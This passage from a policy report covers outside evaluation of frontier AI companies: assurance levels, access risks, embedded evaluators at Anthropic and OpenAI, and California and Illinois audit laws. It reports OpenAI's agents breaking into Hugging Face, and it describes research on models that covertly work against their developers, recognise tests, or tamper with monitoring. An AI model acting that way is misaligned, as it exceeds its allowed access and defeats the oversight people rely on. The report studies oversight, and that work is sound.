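METR thanks staff at each company for their work on the process but doesn't explain why the companies agreed to take part. They agreed about five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in can't have been the reason. It did precede the much closer access that Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators from September. Individual employees also influenced access. In a separate project that spring, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks because a member of its staff had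 suggested it.

### Four levels of assurance

A favourable review means little to readers who don't know how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor relies less on the company's unverified claims.

| Level | Length | What the company opens up | What the auditor could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents and key staff | Gaps between the documents and actual practice |
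| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some inner workings of its main systems, samples of training logs, staff in many departments | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights, and any decision the auditor wants to examine | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
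| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independent audit teams | Completely new ways of cheating |

An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that it had followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor could say that the company had carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. The highest level is meant for situations where the parties trust each other as little as those in an arms-control treaty, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

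The levels also reflect how much of a company the auditor has examined. An auditor may correctly find that a public chatbot is safe while the company's engineers are using a more capable model with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for mistaking a finding about one part for a finding about the whole. The risk of this error is high at AAL-1 and falls at each level above it.

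They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, perhaps those within three months of the best.

In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, and METR's October 2025 review was one of the few examples. According to the paper, AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. AAL-3 appeared very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though both might become possible in 2027 with enough investment. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR, and others belong to organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have an interest in seeing the field grow.

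METR's Frontier Risk Report, published after the paper, falls somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR examined how whole companies used AI internally, which goes beyond AAL-1. But the report covered only four weeks, and METR depended on the companies for much of its information, whereas an AAL-2 auditor would rely mainly on evidence it gathered directly over several months.

### What companies want from outsiders

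The companies' own account is more modest. The Frontier Model Forum, the largest developers' industry body, gave three reasons in August 2025 for a developer to bring in outside assessors:

- to confirm the developer's work, for instance by repeating a test in which a model came just below a dangerous threshold;
- to test the same safety claims by different methods, including attempts to get past the safeguards;
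- to supply expertise or extra staff that the developer lacks.

All of these are useful, but the third is closer to hiring a consultant than to outside scrutiny. The second need not involve an outsider, since the Forum would also accept a developer's own employees if they were independent enough of the team whose work they checked. The Forum says that outside assessments can complement internal work but not replace it, and that few organisations can do these assessments well. It lets the developer decide when an assessment is appropriate.

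The Forum and Brundage and colleagues disagree most about access. The Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access and, at the higher levels, to investigate anything that concerns them. The Forum's rule protects trade secrets and limits what a spy could steal from an evaluator. Its weakness is that someone must decide in advance what is necessary. The METR reviewers, for instance, learned only through correspondence with Anthropic that one employee had never directly answered the survey question.

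Hurel and colleagues tried to make this argument more concrete by asking what dangers each kind of access creates. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, government and elsewhere. Google supported the project. They distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only question a model and read its answers. With grey-box access, they can see some of its inner workings, and with white-box access they can see everything, including its weights and training data.

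They then rated the risk that each type of access creates. Some of their ratings are:

| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Lasting changes to the model | Getting past its safeguards | Accidental leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask it questions | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Read its inner workings | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Change its inner workings | Medium | High | High | Medium |

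A developer could use the full version when an evaluator asks for access. If the evaluator only needs to read the model's inner workings, the main risks are theft and leaks, and the developer could reduce both by limiting how long the access lasts and which files it covers, rather than refusing the request. But leaks do happen. After Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, the whole model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

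The ratings are expert judgements. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative rather than conclusive, and don't try to say how much access is enough. The European code promises evaluators "sufficient" access without defining the word, so a company and an evaluator can both cite the code and still disagree.

### Researchers nobody invited

Most people who study AI models are never invited to evaluate them. They can download an open model, as METR did with the Chinese models, but for models such as ChatGPT and Claude they have to use the public product. A researcher who tests its safeguards may look like someone trying to misuse it. The company could suspend the researcher's account or threaten to sue for breach of its terms of service.

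In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies promise not to sue people, or suspend their accounts, for testing models in good faith and following rules on disclosure. Researchers would not gain access to internal systems, but companies would lose an easy way to punish unwelcome findings.

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to report it. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues followed up with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept a wide range of them, and a shared system for passing them on. Sharing matters because a trick that works on one company's model may also work on its competitors'. Companies had promised rewards for such reports in the 2023 White House pledge, but a reward does not protect a researcher whose report the company does not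 want.

Companies and governments have adopted these ideas only in part. The European code's ban on retaliating against independent evaluators is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for, but it does not clearly protect researchers whom the company did not choose.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending safe harbours to both policymakers and developers. They wanted to limit the protection to people who follow established best practices, because a broader rule could leave nobody liable for harm done in the name of research. Four months later, Hurel and colleagues wrote that strict access limits still restricted where independent researchers could run meaningful tests.

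## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI after the July 2026 break-in

Until the summer of 2026, even invited evaluators did most of their work from outside the companies. By mid-November, six METR employees had office space at Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to host staff from four organisations.

### From the break-in to the September pledges

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter arguing for slower development.

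Employees had already organised in June 2024, when thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. They also wanted an anonymous way for staff to report risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. An evaluator working in the same building could be that organisation, provided staff can speak to it in confidence.

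After the break-in, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate how its agents had behaved. The two groups published their findings on 26 August. According to Reuters, the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written their report without it.

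OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they admitted worrying that a harsh experience might deter developers from calling in evaluators after serious incidents, and this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

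On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", whose title echoes the employees' letter. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his proposal that every frontier company give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during and after training. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same access that day.

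Amodei also said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Like METR, it worries about what models do inside a company before release, when a model could tamper with its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs.

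Apollo is also concerned that models may recognise tests and behave differently in them. An evaluator inside the company can partly address this by reading records of the model's ordinary work, when the model had less reason to suspect a test.

Evaluators were also short of time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, got four business days to assess OpenAI's Astra model before its release. It had agreed to five, and had already reduced the scope of its work to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, and the European code gives the same figure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2024 letter, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power". An embedded team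 could start work long before a company sets a release date.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Cotra argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies also don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Evaluators therefore have to rely on their own judgement, which readers cannot check without seeing the evidence. Working inside a company gives evaluators more evidence, but the public benefits only if they can publish it.

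### The argument over publication

As recently as 5 October, three weeks after the pledges, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies had previously said evaluators should be free of such control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer might prevent leaks, but would also make it harder for staff to speak freely. The ban could cause problems too, since Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR he estimates there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. METR now has agreements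 with both companies, so any such ban can apply only to individuals.

Each company disputed part of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had made clear, in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, that they controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it said, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that it usually redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

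This dispute is hard to settle because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, knowing how much computing power went into a new model would help a competitor copy Anthropic's strategy, but it would also help an evaluator work out how quickly the company's models were becoming more dangerous.

In September, evaluators published an open letter asking, as minimum conditions, for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers also let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

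### What the companies agreed to

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio is in the lowest, where it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it wider access and publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is in effect admitting evaluators in stages, and it alone decides when one moves up. An evaluator in the lowest tier that hopes to move up therefore has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic while Anthropic can still block its report.

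OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November and gave each assessor a separate task:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It also has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring.
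- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's role is the least like outside scrutiny. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

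The main terms of the two programmes are as follows.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Each assessor sees what OpenAI agrees its task requires; Transluce gets a handful of models and can ask for more |
| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others |
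| Payment | None; METR does not accept payment for this work | None for Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks, incidents and practices | Apollo and Transluce write their own conclusions; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to use what employees say |
| Redaction | Narrow categories only; METR may dispute redactions in public | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information; Apollo and Transluce can explain how this affects their conclusions |
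| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Excluded matter | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI; OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |

Under the rule on conversations, if an engineer mentioned to an Apollo researcher that part of the monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent proof. The rule prevents a careless or mistaken remark from becoming a published finding. But OpenAI can refuse to confirm something true. If the company's records don't show it either, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim and explain how this limits its conclusions.

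Apollo also has some protection against selective disclosure. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it might be unfavourable. The commitment helps mainly when Apollo already knows the data exists.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can publish results only about released models. Evaluators wanted to work inside companies partly because final tests came too late, but under this rule the public will learn nothing directly about the models Transluce sees early. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can appeal to it if OpenAI's executives do not resolve a dispute over access or redactions.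 The committee is independent of the company's management but is part of OpenAI's governance.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Two days after OpenAI's announcement, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had linked the programme to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge, and reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

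OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and the company has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use.

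The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. But narrow access can still produce useful evidence. Apollo will assess four specific claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. That is closer to what Cotra wanted companies to claim than a general assurance that OpenAI's models are safe. An evaluator with a broad mandate and six staff might examine many things without reaching a firm conclusion about any of them.

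The restrictions on talking to staff are harder to defend. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee could not safely use this route to report a danger anonymously. The signatories of the 2024 letter had asked for anonymous access to an independent body. Anthropic's terms come closer to providing it, though METR's proposal for private interviews went further than anything Anthropic has announced.

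### Ties between evaluators and companies

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was supposed to be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic announced the partnership in mid-September, before the two had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". NPR pointed out that Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to encourage companies to adopt its AI tools. Accenture referred NPR to press releases that did not address the possible conflict of interest, and Anthropic did not respond.

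Anthropic has since published criteria for independence, which say that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it could probably meet these criteria while profiting from selling Claude. It would fail a stricter rule that excluded any evaluator with something to lose from an unfavorable report.

METR takes no payment but has closer personal ties to the companies. It works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. It has disclosed that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw if it followed the rules for financial auditors, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. METR says it recently adopted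 a conflict-of-interest policy that balances "required skills and potential bias".

The comparison with accountants is reasonable, but accountancy has far more people to choose from. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably had some contact with AI companies during their careers. Excluding everyone with a connection would leave few people able to do the work. A company could instead give two organisations with different connections access to the same evidence, so neither would have to be perfectly independent.

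Gyges also objected, on 16 September, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Anthropic gave up its veto a month later, which weakens his objection but does not answer it. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Companies can also influence who examines them. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

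### Six people and $71 million

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He welcomed the placement but thought that Amodei's comparison with banks worked against Anthropic, because large banks have teams of resident examiners. Since employee-level access also brings an employee's volume of reading, he expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while important matters went unreviewed.

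The teams so far have been small. METR's study of Anthropic, published in November, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 person-weeks. Apollo's six staff would work about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI over four months if they all worked full time.

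Evaluators may be constrained less by money than by a shortage of qualified people. CNBC reported in October that METR had received funding commitments of about $71 million in six months. That would probably pay for dozens of audits at the second of the four levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed. But METR would struggle to find enough people who can judge whether a model is hiding something and who are trusted by both METR and an AI company.

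### METR's November reports

METR published two reports about Anthropic on 5 November. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the work began well before the company's embedded programme and was separate from it. The reports therefore do not show how the October terms work in practice. Under the earlier arrangement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, rather than only narrow categories.

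The main report estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

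The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4, either because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast.

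With inside access, METR found a larger acceleration than an outsider looking only at public models would have seen. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included new models the company had not yet released.

The second report is more awkward for Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August risk report, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's May review had criticised Anthropic's argument but accepted its conclusion. This time METR questioned whether the company had correctly applied its own safety framework, which is much closer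 to an audit.

Cotra went further, writing after she read the main report and the framework that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building more capable AI.) McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its framework.

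Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from fully checking either side. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

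McCandlish's argument has some force, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could make the problem worse. But the more an internal technique accelerates research, the more worrying the evidence of it is, and the stronger his argument for hiding that evidence. A regulator or a second evaluator could see it without publishing it, so his argument supports keeping it from competitors, but not letting only METR assess it.

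A second opinion would have been useful here. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident of this. Its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

### Design, concession and the dates

Anthropic seems to have planned to let evaluators in before anyone forced it to. One METR researcher had worked there for three weeks in the spring, and METR began its larger study on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay. McCandlish says Anthropic started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to accelerate. He has an interest in saying so, and the larger study began after the break-in, but the spring visit supports his account.

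The break-in probably explains why the offer became public and general in September. Amodei's proposal covered every frontier company, and he made it when employees, journalists and politicians were all asking whether developers could control their models. He may have planned the proposal all along, but getting OpenAI to agree within a day would have been much harder in June.

Anthropic's decision not to veto METR's findings looks more like a concession, even though Amodei had promised editorial freedom at the start. Anthropic's negotiators were still asking for strict control on 5 October and had dropped that demand for METR by 15 October. Bad publicity cannot easily explain the change, because their position had shifted by 8 October and Reuters published its story the following week. The evaluators' letter may have helped. METR also had bargaining power because Amodei had named it in his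 pledge, and Anthropic would have had to explain its absence. SecureBio had less and still needs approval to publish.

Pressure played a larger part in OpenAI's programme. Altman made his promise on the same day as Amodei, when refusing would have made OpenAI look less careful than its main competitor just after its own agents had broken into another company. Mowshowitz wrote that no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything, while ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* said that political pressure had forced it to act. Both can be true, because no law required the programme, but OpenAI had signed the White House Accord in September and faced several investigations. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, too late to have prompted agreements that the company had already negotiated.

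OpenAI offered less in November than Altman had promised in September. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory would predict this, because outsiders lose bargaining power as the memory of a crisis fades. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI wanted to start with a small trial. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. If OpenAI only wanted to start small, Transluce should get that access even without another incident.

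## State laws in California, New York and Illinois: the audit requirement dropped and restored

Anthropic and OpenAI still decide how much access to give evaluators. Since 2024, legislators in several American states have tried to take away part of that discretion by requiring the largest developers to hire an outside auditor. California's legislature passed such a requirement in Senate Bill (SB) 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill, and a year later the legislature removed the requirement from a second bill. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026.

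| Bill | Compulsory outside audit | Who learns the result | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California | Yes, of compliance with the bill | The public and the attorney general, in redacted form | Governor's veto, 2024 |
| SB 53, California, July 2025 version | Annual from 2030, of compliance with the developer's own safety protocol | The attorney general gets a summary | Legislators removed the clause by September 2025 |
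| SB 53, final version | None | Not applicable | Became law in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York, final version | None | Not applicable | Became law |
| SB 315, Illinois | Annual from 2028, of compliance with the act | State officials can see the report; the public gets a summary | Became law in July 2026 |

### SB 1047 and the expert report

SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost over $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a shutdown mechanism before training began. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have had to hire an auditor to check its compliance, and a new state board would have set the auditing standards.

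Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider where people would use a system. Both objections concern which models the bill covered, so they are weak evidence of what he thought about audits. Industry had opposed the bill as a whole, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

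Newsom then set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. In its June 2025 report, the group supported transparency but thought it insufficient, because developers alone are "simply inadequate" at understanding the technology and its risks. The group called third-party assessment essential because thousands of people are willing to do it, they come from more varied backgrounds than developers' staff, and they have no commercial ties to the developer.

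These reasons apply better to independent researchers than to a hired auditor. A firm that a developer chooses and pays is closer to what the report calls "second-party contractors". The report is therefore a good argument for letting many outsiders test models but a weaker one for a yearly compliance audit, although legislators cited it in support of the audit. It also records that people who commented on a draft warned that the field was immature, lacked standards and struggled to get access to models.

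### How SB 53 gained and lost its audit

Wiener wrote SB 53 to put the report's recommendations into law. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called it a "watered-down" bill that tried to avoid "spooking industry critics". The bill had no audit clause when it reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025. The committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added one with Wiener's agreement.

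The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It accepted that there were too few auditors and delayed the audit requirement until 2030, arguing that government should help create markets that serve the public. Auditors would have received everything they needed to judge whether a developer followed its safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to check compliance against. They could also have been fined for breaking the rules.

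The committee also cited New York's RAISE Act, which it believed required audits, but it was relying on an early print of the bill. New York dropped that requirement too, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the enacted law has none.

SB 53's audit clause lasted less than two months. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reviewed the bill again in September and listed the provisions that legislators had cut or narrowed "to address opposition concerns", starting with the audit. The committee did not name the opponent who had asked for the cut. Several of the other changes also reduced what outsiders would learn or could do.

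| | July 2025, after the committee's changes | September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a developer discloses about evaluators | How much access they had before release, and any limits on what they could reveal | The extent of their involvement |
| Who has whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
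| Annual revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |

Apart from dropping the audit requirement, the changes to SB 53 also left outside evaluators with less protection. The July text would have banned contracts that stopped outside risk assessors from giving certain information to the attorney general. The committee noted that by September the whistleblower rules did not protect red-teamers or auditors. An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement therefore cannot rely on SB 53 for protection when warning the state about an alarming finding.

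Anthropic supported the September version, praising it for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It thought this applied the working group's principle of "trust but verify". But without an audit requirement, whistleblowers and state officials had to do most of the verifying.

Despite the concessions, the main trade groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association) still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They worried about trade secrets and about million-dollar fines for paperwork errors. They also objected to the revenue threshold because they thought DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build a dangerous model. The working group had made a similar point, but the committee had wanted to spare start-ups.

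### What SB 53 gives employees and the public

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, it must also publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. A developer that meets the computing threshold but has less revenue must publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. Both must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

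Members of the public can report incidents too. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. It publishes an annual summary that doesn't name developers, so a Californian might learn that there were six serious incidents in a year but not that one company was responsible for five of them.

An employee whose job includes managing these risks can report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and the developer must not retaliate. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's disclosure rules. Large developers must also let such employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on its response.

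The trade groups thought existing whistleblower law was enough. The working group had explained that it might not be, because many protections cover only reports of illegal acts, and releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy may not be illegal. SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. But its anonymous channel carries reports only to the employer, which is less than the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter had asked for.

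### Illinois restores the audit

Illinois took most of its law from California and New York. The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026 and the House by 110 to 0, according to AnIntent (2026), a blog that cites NBC News. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. He said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to, as WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports.

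The Illinois law's incident reporting and whistleblower rules resemble California's, but developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also hire an independent auditor every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the whistleblower rules start in January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start in January 2028.

The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the job. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), which studied the Illinois bill while considering one of its own, the auditor's signed report must include:

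- whether the developer has substantially complied with the act;
- any material departures from it, and the reasons for them;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- the auditor's methods, staff and conflicts of interest.

The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the report. The developer has to publish only a high-level summary, so the public depends on the company's description of its own audit. Only the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law, and the fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

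This kind of audit measures a company largely against promises it wrote itself. Suppose Halden AI promises in its framework to spend two weeks testing whether a new model can help someone attack waterworks. The auditor must report a material failure, such as stopping after three days, but does not have to say whether two weeks was long enough. A company with a vague framework could pass more easily than one with a demanding one.

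The auditing standards are another weakness. Auditors in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the California trade groups had described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent" and without comprehensive standards. Auditors and developers in Illinois therefore have about 18 months to agree on what a proper audit involves. They could borrow from financial auditing, which has well-developed methods for testing a company's controls but none for deciding whether a model is hiding its abilities.

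OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. They already worked with outside evaluators, so the law would probably add less to their workload than to a competitor's. A basic audit would cost a company just above the threshold about 0.12% of its revenue, even at the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimate. The shortage of qualified auditors matters more than the cost, though it is less serious because only a few AI companies are big enough to need an audit.

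In March 2024 Anthropic expected the law to require outside testing eventually, but thought that nobody yet knew which standards would work. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that it was time "to go beyond transparency", and that the authorities should be able to block the release of unsafe models, as they can with aircraft. The rules Anthropic proposed alongside his essay went further than Illinois did, because they would have evaluators publish their own reviews, including any disagreement with the developer about the level of risk.

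Illinois's audit rule could influence practice across the country, because a developer is unlikely to maintain separate safety procedures for one state. Legislators estimated that California, New York and Illinois together account for about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard, though Congress could override them.

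### Registered auditors and licensed verifiers in California

In California, by contrast, Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

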